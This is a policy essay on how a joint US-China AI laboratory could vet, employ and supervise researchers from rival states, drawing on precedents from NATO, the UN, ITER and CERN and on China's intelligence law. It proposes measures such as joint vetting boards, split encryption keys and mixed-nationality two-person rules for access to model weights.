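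Members can leave ITER, but the others cannot expel them. According to *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*, a page on the Leave Russia campaign website, the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, confirmed in 2025 that this rule protected Russia's place. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma for Brussels, which regards fusion as a strategic priority but still depends on Russian expertise and technology.

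Olena Lapenko of DiXi Group, a Ukrainian organisation, argues that ITER gives Russia access to technology with possible military uses, and that the project's legal immunities weaken sanctions. *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере* (2026), European Pravda's summary of her article, presents CERN's break with Russia as proof that political will matters more than legal obstacles. Her concern about technology is reasonable, but the comparison is not quite fair, because Russia was not a member of CERN, which could wait for their agreement to expire. To remove Russia from ITER, the other members would have to change or break the founding treaty and find someone else to make the Russian parts.

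### NATO and home-state clearance

NATO's members share military plans and intelligence, so its staff need security clearances. The alliance uses home-state clearance, in which each member vets its own nationals and the others accept the result. A 1997 agreement requires members to clear their nationals before they handle NATO information classified as confidential or above. Each country has a national security authority responsible for the system.

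Suppose an Estonian applies for a NATO headquarters job that involves secret documents. NATO can choose her for the post, but Estonia has to vet her. Its investigators check her history and decide whether her loyalty and reliability make the risk acceptable. Estonia then certifies that she has a clearance, and NATO briefs her on its security rules, including need-to-know. American and German investigators do not repeat the check, although allies can ask each other for help with an investigation. If Estonia later withdraws the clearance, she can no longer do the job.

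This arrangement deals with missing records, because Estonian officials can read Estonian police files, talk to her former colleagues and judge whether her story makes sense. She also does not have to tell the Americans everything about her debts and family troubles. NATO's security office inspects how members protect its information, so they do not have to take each other's security entirely on trust. But the inspectors examine the system, and would not necessarily discover that an official had lied about a particular person.

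Relying on another country's clearances can go badly wrong, as the case of Herman Simm shows. Simm had been a police officer in Soviet Estonia and briefly ran the national police after independence. He joined the Estonian defence ministry in 1995, and Russian intelligence recruited him the same year. He later headed the ministry's security department, which handled NATO's classified information and security clearances. When Estonia joined NATO in 2004, its new allies began to rely on that department, and Simm had been a Russian agent for about nine years.

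Police arrested Simm in September 2008, and the following February an Estonian court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison for treason. In 2010, the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that a classified NATO assessment called him the most damaging spy in the alliance's history. Unlike most spies, someone in Simm's position could help another agent get a clearance, or tell Moscow which officials had problems that a recruiter could exploit. It is not publicly known whether he did either.

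Simm's Soviet career was no secret, but Estonia had few experienced officials without one. More careful vetting might have caught him. That is harder to say of Rainer Rupp, a West German whom East German intelligence had recruited as a student. West Germany had plenty of investigators and good records, yet it cleared him. He joined NATO's headquarters in 1977 and passed on its documents for more than a decade.

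Thousands of people have held NATO clearances, so two cases are not enough to estimate how often home-state clearance fails. They do show how one state's mistake can expose every ally, because the allies accept each other's clearances. The leaks also harmed the home states, as in the case of Klaus Fuchs, and Estonia and Germany both prosecuted their spies. Beijing would have much less reason to prosecute a Chinese researcher who had brought it American secrets.

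Disputes between allies can also disrupt their military cooperation. France withdrew from NATO's integrated military command in 1966, and allied headquarters had to leave the country, though France stayed in the alliance. In 2019, the United States removed Turkey, a fellow NATO member, from the multinational programme that builds the F-35 fighter because Turkey had bought a Russian air-defence system. Turkish pilots training in the United States had to stop, although the decision did not depend on suspicion of any individual pilot.

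### The arrangements compared

| | CERN | Space Station and ITER | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is secret | Very little of the research | Detailed designs, manufacturing methods and some internal documents | Military plans, intelligence and other classified information |
| Who vets | Home institutions choose most visiting scientists; there is no general security clearance | Station partners propose their own crews, and NASA controls access to its sites; France can check anyone entering ITER | The person's home state |
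| Who can refuse a person | CERN | The station's partners through the crew panel, and the United States through visas and site access; at ITER, France or the project itself | The home state by refusing a clearance, or NATO by not hiring the person |
| What happened when relations broke down | CERN cut off Russian institutes but kept JINR and Russians employed elsewhere | Russia stayed in both projects | France left the military command but stayed an ally; in the separate F-35 programme, the United States removed Turkey |

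The American and Chinese owners of a joint AI laboratory would want to share secrets with a partner they distrust. NATO's members share secrets, and the Space Station's partners work with states they distrust. None of these four organisations has staff from rival states working together on jointly owned secrets.

### Are there any counterexamples?

The IAEA is the closest precedent for a shared facility staffed by rivals. Americans, Russians and Chinese all work for it, and its inspectors handle confidential information about nuclear sites in countries that may distrust the inspectors' home states. But this information belongs to the inspected country, which can refuse individual inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors, about a third of the agency's core team there. Inspectors also only check other people's work.

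In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test range to find out whether they could verify limits on nuclear testing. The experiment shows that rivals can admit each other's experts to a weapons site for a narrow purpose. Each government kept its bomb designs secret, and the visitors left when the measurements were over.

The Soviet Union and China began sharing nuclear secrets and staff in the 1950s, when they were allies. Soviet specialists helped to build China's nuclear industry until Moscow called them home in 1960, as the alliance broke down. Their Chinese colleagues kept the knowledge they had gained, and China tested its first bomb four years later.

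Sharing secrets only among allies does not keep out people from other countries. In the early 1970s, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were jointly developing centrifuges to enrich uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch subcontractor and helped translate secret design documents. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 and used what he had learned in its nuclear weapons programme.

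The IAEA is an exception to the claim that rivals never share secrets and staff. However, no publicly known project has brought researchers from established rivals together to produce new secrets for joint use. This is a reason for caution in citing CERN or the Space Station as a precedent for a joint AI laboratory.

The narrower claim does not show that such a laboratory would fail. The projects compared here are famous and have published many of their rules, whereas a secret project between rivals might never appear in a comparison like this. Governments may also have had little reason to try, because they could usually build what they needed alone or with allies. With no known attempts, we cannot estimate a success rate from the record. Even ten independent failures would be compatible with a true success rate of about one in four, at the usual 95% confidence level.

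## What a home state can demand of its nationals

Vetting is meant to identify people who might betray a laboratory. Critics of sharing staff with China object that an honest researcher could pass every check and still leak, because Beijing can order her to. They usually cite one article of a 2017 Chinese law.

### Article 7 and its two readings

Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they know about that work. Article 10 allows intelligence agencies to operate at home and abroad, and Article 14 allows them to require "necessary" help from citizens.

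The duty of secrecy could cause a joint laboratory as much trouble as the duty to help. If a Chinese intelligence officer approached a Chinese researcher, any sensible laboratory would require her to report it, but doing so might break Chinese law. Under Article 29 of the National Intelligence Law, leaking secrets about intelligence work can lead to 15 days' detention, or to prosecution in serious cases.

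In a letter objecting to Chinese staff at the national laboratories, U.S. Senators Cotton and Lee wrote that the duty to cooperate binds every Chinese citizen "regardless of where they reside".

China's National Intelligence Law may apply to Chinese citizens living abroad. Mannheimer Swartling's *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019) compares it with China's Cyber Security Law, which applies only within Chinese territory. The intelligence law has no such limit, so the Swedish law firm concluded that it "could be construed" to cover citizens abroad. But the firm was reading an English translation literally and did not claim to interpret the law as a Chinese court would. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national centre on China, thinks the law covers citizens abroad.

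US counterintelligence officials have been more cautious than the senators. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned American companies operating in China that Chinese laws "may also compel" the Chinese nationals they employ there. The warning leaves open what the law requires of a Chinese citizen in California.

Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar who founded the website China Law Translate, reads the law much more narrowly in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024). He doubts that Article 7 was ever meant to make citizens gather or share information. Article 11, the law's clearest description of what the intelligence agencies should collect, covers foreign-linked activity that endangers China's security, which doesn't obviously include an AI laboratory's training methods. Tanner, however, notes in *Beijing's New National Intelligence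 Law* (2017) that the law never defines "intelligence" and that Article 2 ties it to almost any national interest, including economic development.

Daum and Tanner also differ over what happens to someone who refuses. Article 28 punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work with dismissal, up to 15 days' detention or, if the obstruction is a crime, prosecution. Daum points out that the law sets no penalty for merely failing to help. But Tanner observes that the law doesn't define how obstruction differs from a failure to help, and gives nobody an explicit right to refuse.

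No public court case seems to have settled any of this. The fullest argument came from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which wanted to persuade foreign governments that its equipment was safe. Yang (2019) reported in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* that the company's Chinese lawyers claimed the law did not reach its employees outside China. A Chinese vice-minister said that Beijing asks its companies abroad to obey local laws. Other lawyers Yang interviewed were unconvinced, and one said that China had no legal way to challenge such a demand.

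The senators present a disputed reading as settled. The text gives reasonable support to the idea that the duty follows citizens abroad, but much weaker support to the idea that they must steal whatever an officer asks for.

This dispute has limited bearing on vetting, because Article 7 applies equally to every Chinese citizen and so cannot be used to distinguish between applicants. The state's power also does not depend on Article 7. Daum himself accepts that a direct request from security officials would be hard to resist. Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, wrote that the pressures available to the Chinese government are "not at all limited to criminal prosecution", according to the blog post *Huawei* (2019). Clarke was criticising the Huawei opinion, which Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania largely supported. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong,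 told Yang that the question of territory was "a red herring", because people who refuse the state will face consequences regardless of the law.

### Pressure through families

Although Chinese police cannot lawfully detain a researcher in California, they can visit her parents in Chengdu. There is good evidence that Chinese officials pressure relatives in this way. In 2017, people working for the Chinese government brought an elderly man from China to New Jersey to warn his son, a former official wanted in China, that the family would suffer if he did not return. In June 2023, a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over the campaign, including a retired New York police sergeant.

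Gulchehra Hoja, a Uyghur journalist at the American broadcaster Radio Free Asia, told Congress in 2018 that the Chinese authorities had detained more than 20 of her relatives. Students have described milder pressure. Nearly a third of the 32 students from China and Hong Kong whom Amnesty International interviewed for *On my campus, I am afraid* (2024) said officials had harassed their families over what the students did abroad. Amnesty was looking for people who had experienced repression, so we can't infer much from this share about Chinese students in general.

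None of these people worked in a secret laboratory. Beijing wanted a fugitive to come home and critics to be quiet, and it could pursue both aims fairly openly. Recruiting a researcher through her parents is riskier, because she might tell the laboratory's security staff. If China co-owned the laboratory, it would also gain less from recruiting her, because it would need her only for what the Americans withheld.

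Foreign citizenship offers limited protection. Carlsson notes that the Chinese authorities can pressure someone through relatives or property in China, whatever passport that person carries. China does not recognise dual nationality, and it has claimed that Gui Minhai, a Swedish publisher it imprisoned, had become a Chinese citizen again.

Carlsson also argues that the duty to help the intelligence services predates the 2017 law, which confirmed existing practice. If she is right, repealing Article 7 would not remove the problem, and a promise by Beijing not to apply it to the laboratory's staff would remove only part of the pressure on them.

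### The promise of independence at the United Nations

International organisations employed people from rival states long before anyone proposed a joint AI laboratory. The founders of the United Nations saw that governments might try to control their nationals on its staff and wrote two articles of its Charter to prevent it.

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids the staff to seek or receive instructions from any government. It also commits governments not to try to influence the staff in their work. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff. The "paramount consideration" must be efficiency, competence and integrity, although he should also recruit from as many parts of the world as possible.

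The Soviet Union signed the Charter and largely ignored these rules. It chose which of its citizens would apply and lent them to the UN for a few years at a time. Under this arrangement, called secondment, the home state remains the employer to which the official will return. Soviet staff also had to hand part of their UN salaries to their government. An official who wanted a decent job and a flat in Moscow after five years in New York had good reason to please the Soviet mission.

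*Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat*, published by the US Senate Intelligence Committee in May 1985, reported that about 800 Soviet citizens worked for the UN worldwide and that roughly a quarter of those in the Secretariat were intelligence officers. The rest had to help the KGB, the Soviet security service, when it asked. The following year, the FBI arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet physicist on the UN's staff, after he paid a student who had been working with the FBI for classified documents.

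The committee's estimate came from one side of the Cold War and rested on secret evidence, so outsiders cannot check it. But it is one of the few published figures for the share of agents among staff from a rival state, and it is far higher than the 4 in 2,000 used earlier to illustrate polygraph screening. In a group of 100 people with 25 agents, the same hypothetical test would flag 20 agents and 12 innocent people. About 5 in 8 of the people flagged would be agents, compared with about 1 in 100 in the earlier example. Even so, the UN would have done more good by choosing its Soviet staff itself than by screening them.

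A state can lose control of a national abroad even when it can reach that person's family. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat and one of the UN's most senior officials, secretly worked for the CIA for more than two years before he defected in April 1978. His wife returned to Moscow and died there within weeks, by suicide according to the Soviet authorities. His case gives Beijing a reason to worry about sending its researchers to a laboratory in America.

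### Yakimetz and the three Chinese officials

Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen, joined the UN in 1977 as a reviser of Russian translations and later moved to its planning office. He applied for asylum in the United States in February 1983 and resigned from his posts in the Soviet government. The UN kept paying him but barred him from its building. His supervisor thought well of his work and had recommended keeping him, but the UN let his contract run out that December.

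Yakimetz argued that the UN had let Moscow decide whether he could stay. In 1984, the UN's Administrative Tribunal, which heard disputes between the organisation and its staff, ruled against him. It found that he had been on secondment, which the UN could not extend without the Soviet government's consent. The Secretary-General could still have given him a new appointment separate from the secondment, but was not obliged to.

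The International Court of Justice reviewed the ruling in an advisory opinion in May 1987. By 11 votes to 3, it found that the tribunal had made no error of law about the Charter. It also accepted that the Secretary-General had given Yakimetz the "reasonable consideration" he was due. Stephen Schwebel, one of the dissenters, thought the UN had in effect treated Soviet consent as necessary, which would have let a government interfere with the Secretary-General's power to appoint staff.

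When the UN declined to keep three Chinese officials, Qiu, Zhou and Yao, it treated them as seconded from the Chinese government. In 1990 the tribunal found that they had never been on a valid secondment, which requires an agreement between the home government, the organisation and the employee. The Chinese government's wishes therefore did not legally prevent the UN from considering them for longer careers.

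The type of contract explains much of the difference between these cases. A laboratory that accepts seconded staff gives their home state a legal say in how long they stay, while one that employs them directly can keep them even if the home state objects. However, direct employment would not have made life easier for Yakimetz's relatives in the Soviet Union, whom no tribunal in New York could protect.

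### The president of Interpol

Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice-minister of public security, became president of Interpol in November 2016. In late September 2018, he flew from France to China and disappeared. His wife reported him missing to the French police. On 7 October, the Chinese authorities announced that they were investigating him, and Interpol received his resignation the same day, which it accepted without being able to speak to him.

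A Chinese court sentenced Meng to thirteen and a half years in prison in January 2020 for taking bribes. His wife, who received asylum in France, says the case was political. The Communist Party accused him not only of corruption but also of refusing to carry out its decisions.

Meng's case, often cited as proof that China controls its nationals in international bodies, is weaker evidence about ordinary staff. He held an elected, largely ceremonial post and remained a Chinese minister throughout, so Beijing could claim to be disciplining one of its own officials. He may also have been corrupt. The case does show that an international title gives almost no protection to someone who goes home, and a researcher would have far less public attention to protect her.

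### American loyalty checks at the United Nations

Democracies have also put pressure on their citizens who work for international organizations. In 1952, a Senate subcommittee questioned Americans at the UN about Communism, and some refused to answer. Trygve Lie, the Secretary-General, dismissed some of them. He also let FBI agents fingerprint and interview American employees inside UN headquarters.

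On 9 January 1953, President Truman signed Executive Order 10422, which set up loyalty investigations of Americans who worked for the UN or wanted to. The US government would tell the Secretary-General if it had a reasonable doubt about someone's loyalty to the United States. He still formally decided whom to employ, but he had to consider how the US government, the UN's largest funder, would react if he ignored its advice. In 1954, even Ralph Bunche, an American UN official who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, had to defend himself before a loyalty board, which cleared him.

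The UN's tribunal ruled in favour of eleven of the dismissed Americans in 1953. The United States opposed paying them, but the World Court advised the following year that the General Assembly could not refuse to pay. In 1984, an American appeals court found the loyalty test unconstitutional in the case of a doctor who wanted to work for the World Health Organization.

These checks went against the spirit of Article 100, because officials who depend on their government's approval are less free to ignore its wishes. But the order did not tell Americans to pass information to Washington, whereas the Senate committee said Soviet staff had to pass it to Moscow. The people the order harmed could also challenge it in court, and some won, though ending the loyalty test took three decades. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably cite this history if the Americans claimed only Beijing would put pressure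 on its staff.

### China's exit controls

In 2026, China tightened its control over whether AI researchers can leave the country. Leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before going abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times in May. Beijing had long placed similar restrictions on nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. In AI, the authorities decide whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer.

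By September, spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the Chinese industry ministry did not respond to either. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people the restrictions cover, or whether they apply to the families of everyone on the list.

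China's cabinet, the State Council, published a separate set of rules in July, and they took effect on 15 September. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the authorities can bar citizens from leaving if they break technology import or export rules, or are deemed to endanger "industrial or technological security". Citizens who engage in illegal activities abroad can face an exit ban of six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that officials could define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

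These controls would work first as a veto over a joint laboratory's hiring. If the laboratory offers a job to a DeepSeek engineer who is on the list, he cannot leave China until officials agree. Officials could keep their best people at home, or approve only engineers they expected to be cooperative. The laboratory would still interview and vet the applicants, but Beijing would already have chosen them, much as Moscow chose its staff for the UN.

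Once he had joined, the same controls would give Beijing a hold over him. If his wife and daughter needed permission to visit him, an official could delay it without making a threat or putting anything in writing. He would also risk being unable to return to his job each time he went home. Knowing this, he might start volunteering small pieces of information to stay in favour before anyone asked him for anything.

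The Chinese researcher from the earlier examples left China four years ago, so Beijing could not have stopped her from applying. It could still refuse to let her leave again after a visit to her parents. She could protect herself by never going back, but that would be a lot to give up to keep a job, and it would not protect her parents. It would also make her less useful for reassuring Beijing.

Officials apparently introduced the controls to keep valuable knowledge in China, not to collect foreign secrets. A joint laboratory would therefore need Beijing to make an exception for the people it is trying hardest to keep. Democracies have also restricted their nationals' travel. The US State Department refused the chemist Linus Pauling a passport in 1952 because of his politics, and it could deny passports to suspected Communists until the Supreme Court stopped the practice in 1958. The United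 States has no comparable approval system for AI researchers today, so China would have more control over its nationals in a joint laboratory than the United States would have over its own.

### How often does pressure work?

The law shows what Chinese officials can try to demand, and the cases show that some officials have put pressure on families. We can't tell from either how often officers approach researchers abroad, or how often those researchers give in.

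Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 Chinese nationals. If Chinese officers approach 1% of them each year and one in ten gives in, the laboratory has one coerced leak a year. If they approach 20% and half give in, it has 100. A security officer would probably accept the risk in the first case and close the laboratory in the second. Article 7 and the public facts about Meng Hongwei are consistent with both cases, so they can't show which is closer to the truth.

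Refusals are especially hard to count. A researcher who refuses has good reason to keep quiet, because if she reports the approach she might anger officials in China and lose her job in America. Someone who gives in will hide it too. Most cases that become public are ones where the pressure was clumsy, or where the victim had already broken with Beijing and had little left to lose.

The best evidence about recruitment often comes from the archives of states that have collapsed. After East Germany fell, historians could read the files of the Stasi, its secret police, including records of people who refused to inform. Helmut Müller-Enbergs, who studied the Stasi's informers, found that blackmail was a fairly rare means of recruitment and political conviction much more common. This is only mildly reassuring, because Stasi officers could often find willing helpers among millions of citizens.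 An officer who needs a secret from one particular laboratory has far fewer people to choose from and may be quicker to use threats.

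## Designs for a joint AI laboratory with staff from rival states

Nobody knows how many of a joint laboratory's staff would pass on secrets if an official at home asked them to, so the designers would have to choose rules that still work if the number is high. The published proposals cover who would own such a laboratory and what it would build in much more detail than how it would choose and supervise its staff.

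### What the proposals say about staff

Goldstein and Salib imagine a laboratory called "OpenSeek", after OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investments into it, so that it would soon hold the world's largest stock of computing power. They would also split the computing power for running finished models about equally, because a country gains little from a model that it cannot run at scale. Goldstein and Salib discuss how to attract the best staff, but they do not mention vetting, compartmentalization or what happens when a researcher goes home.

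Hausenloy and colleagues take security far more seriously. They would add a worldwide ban on training advanced AI anywhere else, and they suggest a neutral site such as Singapore. Neither Washington nor Beijing could then empty the laboratory by cancelling visas, although American export controls would still apply to technology sent there from the United States. The proposal includes strict background checks, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would carry them out or what would happen if two member states disagreed about an applicant, which are the hard questions in vetting a researcher from China.

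*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) largely avoids the problems of vetting staff from rival states by proposing a project run by the United States, its allies and private companies. Allies could vet their own nationals, as NATO members do. Belfield argues that such a project would be less adversarial than one run by a single state or a large technology company. Beijing would have little reason to see it that way while excluded from the project, and "Agreements with adversaries" come only in the last of the plan's five phases.

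### Are leaks between partners a feature?

Goldstein and Salib argue that "leaks are a feature" between rival states that need to advance together, which is a reason to worry less about staff. They point out that engineers from competing companies swap ideas at Silicon Valley house parties, though the companies dislike it.

If both governments have agreed to share a result, a researcher who passes it to her own country is not leaking a secret. For example, a Chinese researcher who tells a colleague in Beijing about a training method that China is entitled to is only passing on information that China would otherwise have received in a report.

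The argument does not apply to leaks to outsiders. Gossip that carries a method to Beijing can also carry it to Moscow or a private company, and when staff are encouraged to talk freely, it is harder to notice when they talk to the wrong people. On this point, at least, the owners' interests coincide, since both lose if a third party gets the work without paying for it.

A more serious problem is that either country could run a secret national project that combined everything the joint laboratory learned with its own discoveries, which it would not share. The joint laboratory reassures its owners only while it stays ahead of all other projects, and leaks could help one of those projects overtake it.

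A secret project would need a great many chips, which are hard to hide. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could use as much electricity as a city of a million people. But he also warns that better algorithms would weaken this check, and staff would be leaking exactly those. A secret project with a tenth of the laboratory's computing power could match the laboratory if it had all of its methods and made one discovery of its own that made training ten times as efficient. Goldstein and Salib would presumably answer that both states had already put their computing power into the joint project, but somebody would have to verify that promise too.

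The argument is about leaks, so it does not apply to sabotage. A state with a secret project would have a motive for sabotage, because it would gain if one of the joint laboratory's training runs were spoiled or if the laboratory spent six months on a dead end.

The laboratory could preserve the sound part of Goldstein and Salib's argument by giving every employee a written list of the results they may report to their government, with dates. Without such a list, honest employees would not know when they were breaking the rules, and investigators would struggle to prove deliberate violations.

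### Security level 5 with both rivals inside

RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five security levels for protecting AI models. Level 1 stops amateur hackers. Level 5 is meant to stop the most capable state espionage organisations, which can have more than 1,000 specialists, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Such an organisation could break into the network, recruit employees at every rank and tamper with chips before delivery, all at once. It could also learn about a model from a building's electricity use. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached level 3, which would probably stop criminal gangs and insiders.

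Level 5 puts a heavy burden on staff. They might work in sealed rooms without phones or fitness trackers, on computers with no outside connection. Background checks can take months or years, and monitoring continues afterwards. AI Frontiers reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks after the contractor Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013. Researchers with other offers may not accept these conditions. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, predicted that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

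Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the levels, replies that the strictest rules need not cover everyone, because most research does not require direct access to the full model's weights. If only 40 of a joint laboratory's 2,000 staff needed such access, it could concentrate its most intrusive checks on those 40. The rules would protect research methods much less well than weights, because many of the other 1,960 staff would know the methods.

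The bigger difficulty is that China, which would own half of a joint laboratory, is Nevo's example of an adversary that would make level 5 necessary. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop determined states without government help. An American laboratory could get that help from the NSA. The NSA and its Chinese counterpart would probably refuse to help a joint laboratory, because each would have to show the other how it protects a building, which would reveal a good deal about how to break into one.

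The owners might do better with ordinary commercial equipment that both can inspect. For example, the laboratory could buy ten identical devices and let each side choose two at random to take apart. Tampering with many devices would then be risky, though a single altered one would probably escape inspection.

### Deciding whom to admit

Neither state could rely on the other's vetting alone, so the laboratory would need a joint vetting board, with members from both states and perhaps a neutral chair. Each state could contribute the records it can reach, which would give the board a fuller, though still incomplete, file on each applicant. Because spies are rare and most people who show warning signs are innocent, the board should have to explain any refusal and let the applicant appeal.

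The main objection is that the best evidence is often secret. Suppose the FBI knows from an intercepted call that an applicant has met a Chinese intelligence officer. If it tells a vetting board with Chinese members, Beijing will learn that the Americans are listening. Britain has faced a milder version of this problem in deportation cases, where a security-cleared lawyer can see secret evidence on behalf of the person facing deportation, who cannot. A joint laboratory could use a lawyer from a neutral country, but both intelligence services would have to trust that lawyer with their sources.

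Some evidence would therefore never reach the board, so there is a case for giving each state a **limited right of refusal**, which would let it reject some of the other's nationals without giving reasons. An unlimited right would let either government choose the other's team or remove anyone whose work it disliked. With a limit of 5% a year, the United States could turn away 50 of 1,000 Chinese researchers, so it would have to save its refusals for people it knew something specific about.

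A quota does little about pressure from staff members' home governments. If Beijing could direct 300 of the 1,000, even a perfectly informed American official could remove only 50 of them in a year. An applicant refused under the quota would also have no chance to correct a mistake. The laboratory could limit the harm to her by keeping the refusal confidential and paying compensation, so that she would not be suspected of spying when she looked for other work.

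Neither state should be able to veto the appointment of its own citizens, since it could use that power to fill the laboratory with obedient people. China could still do much the same by refusing to let its researchers leave the country.

### What the home states would have to promise

The laboratory would need commitments from both governments that are more precise than the United Nations Charter's general ban on governments instructing UN staff. Neither government would ask an employee for anything outside the agreed list of results. Each would approve exit permits or visas for employees, their spouses and their children for the full length of the contract. Beijing would exempt employees from any legal duty to keep secret an approach by its intelligence officers. Washington would promise not to recruit the Chinese staff as informants, and would exempt the laboratory from export rules that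 could suddenly exclude them.

A joint laboratory could detect some breaches of a government's promise not to pressure researchers through their families. It might never learn what an official said on a visit to a researcher's parents, but it could see that her husband's exit permit took four months when her colleagues' families waited a week. The treaty could attach an automatic penalty to unexplained delays, such as suspending that state's access to new results, so that nobody had to prove a threat.

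The laboratory depends on employees to report threats against them that leave no trace. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that staff in an American government AI project could raise safety concerns through a representative, who would keep their names secret. A joint laboratory could offer the same channel to employees under pressure. The representative might move an employee to less sensitive work without telling either government why. Reporting would still be risky, because a sudden transfer could alert the officer who had approached the employee.

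The laboratory should also **employ its staff directly** instead of taking them on secondment, so that no government has a legal say in whether they stay. It would pay their salaries and pensions, and ideally help them find their next job. One practical objection is that staff would still think about their future employers. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would start as a merger of existing companies, and an engineer from DeepSeek may well expect to go back there.

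Direct employment also weakens one of the reasons for mixing the staff, since Beijing might not feel reassured by researchers who owed it nothing. One possible solution is for the laboratory to employ the researchers while each government openly sends a small team of observers, who could attend meetings and inspect records but not handle the weights.

### Limiting what one person can take

**Compartments** would reduce the damage from anyone who got past the board, but they conflict with the exchange of ideas that Goldstein and Salib hope for. Hausenloy and colleagues, who favour compartments, accept that centralised and secretive research could be inefficient. Some staff would also need to see across compartments, as Fuchs did, to make the parts work together. In a joint laboratory, a compartment staffed entirely from one country could run a secret national project. Every compartment would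 therefore need staff from both states, and both states would have to know it existed, though not necessarily what it was working on.

The design must also ensure that **no individual can copy the weights**. The laboratory could encrypt them and split the key between the two states. For example, if the key were the four binary digits 1011, the American side could hold a random string, 0110, and the Chinese side could hold 1101. Adding the two strings digit by digit, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, gives 1011. Either string alone reveals nothing about the key. Real keys can be split the same way but are much longer, often 256 binary digits.

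Splitting the key protects the stored file, but the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the chip that even the machine's operators cannot read. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked work in AI security by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Better personnel vetting was also among their priorities, but it ranked outside the top ten for importance.

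Engineers still have to design and build the tamper-proof module. Even a perfect one would not stop somebody from asking the model enough questions to train a cheaper model to imitate its answers. The laboratory would have to limit how many answers each person could collect, as well as who could open the file.

The treaty could also undo this protection. Goldstein and Salib would give each country its own version of the model. If each government took a copy home, a thief could target whichever government's site was less secure, and the laboratory's guards would protect only one of three copies. Keeping every copy under joint guard would be safer, but each state would then need its rival's consent to run the model, even in a crisis, and neither is likely to accept that.

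### Pairs from different states

Any task that directly involves the weights should require two people, one from each state. A calculation shows why their nationality matters. Suppose China can direct 30% of its nationals at the laboratory, through loyalty, ambition or fear, and has recruited 0.2% of the Americans. These figures are illustrative, but 30% is close to the Senate committee's estimate that a quarter of Soviet staff in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers.

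The probability that two Chinese employees are both under Beijing's direction is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or about 1 in 11. For one Chinese and one American employee, it is 0.3 × 0.002 = 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700. For two Americans, it is 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.000004, or 1 in 250,000.

The laboratory also has to stop the United States from taking more than its share, so it needs more than a rule that only Americans handle the weights, even if an American security officer might favor one. Suppose the US government can likewise direct 30% of the American staff and has recruited 0.2% of the Chinese staff.

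| Who works together | Both act for China | Both act for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese employees | 0.09 | 0.000004 |
| Two Americans | 0.000004 | 0.09 |
| One of each | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |

Only mixed pairs keep both risks low. If the 40 people with direct access formed 20 fixed mixed pairs, the chance that China controlled both members of at least one pair would be about 1.2%, compared with about 85% if every pair consisted of two Chinese employees.

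These results assume that each partner's loyalties are independent of the other's. In practice, a Chinese employee who works for Beijing could spend a year learning about her American partner's debts and disappointments. If this raised the chance that he had been recruited from 0.2% to 5%, the chance that both were acting for China would be 25 times higher, at 1.5%. Changing partners regularly would make such recruitment harder. But if all 20 Chinese employees eventually worked with all 20 Americans, the chance that two people acting for China would be paired at some point would rise to about 4%. The laboratory should at least assign pairs at random and forbid people to swap shifts, so that two agents could not arrange to work together.

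Carelessness is probably a greater danger than treachery. If an honest partner misses one theft in ten because he is tired or does not understand the command on the screen, the risk for a mixed pair rises to about 3%, fifty times the original figure. The two-person rule needs a system that shows the second person in plain words what is about to be copied and where, and copies nothing until he approves.

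Each person added to an approval rule makes theft of the weights less likely, but a research method becomes harder to protect as more people learn it. Copying weights takes an act at a particular place and time, which a second person can prevent, whereas anyone who knows a method can remember it and pass it on without help. With the same figures, the chance that at least one member of a mixed pair acts for China is about 30%. If five Chinese and five American researchers know a method, the chance that at least one of them does is about 83%. Pairing may even spread methods faster, because partners teach each other how they work.

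Mixed pairs are more useful against sabotage, because two engineers who answer to different governments can repeat each other's safety tests.

### When staff leave

**Rules on leaving** must cover methods because no other part of the design does. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a ban on similar work, but it would be hard to enforce in China, so the laboratory needs a rule that does not depend on the home state.

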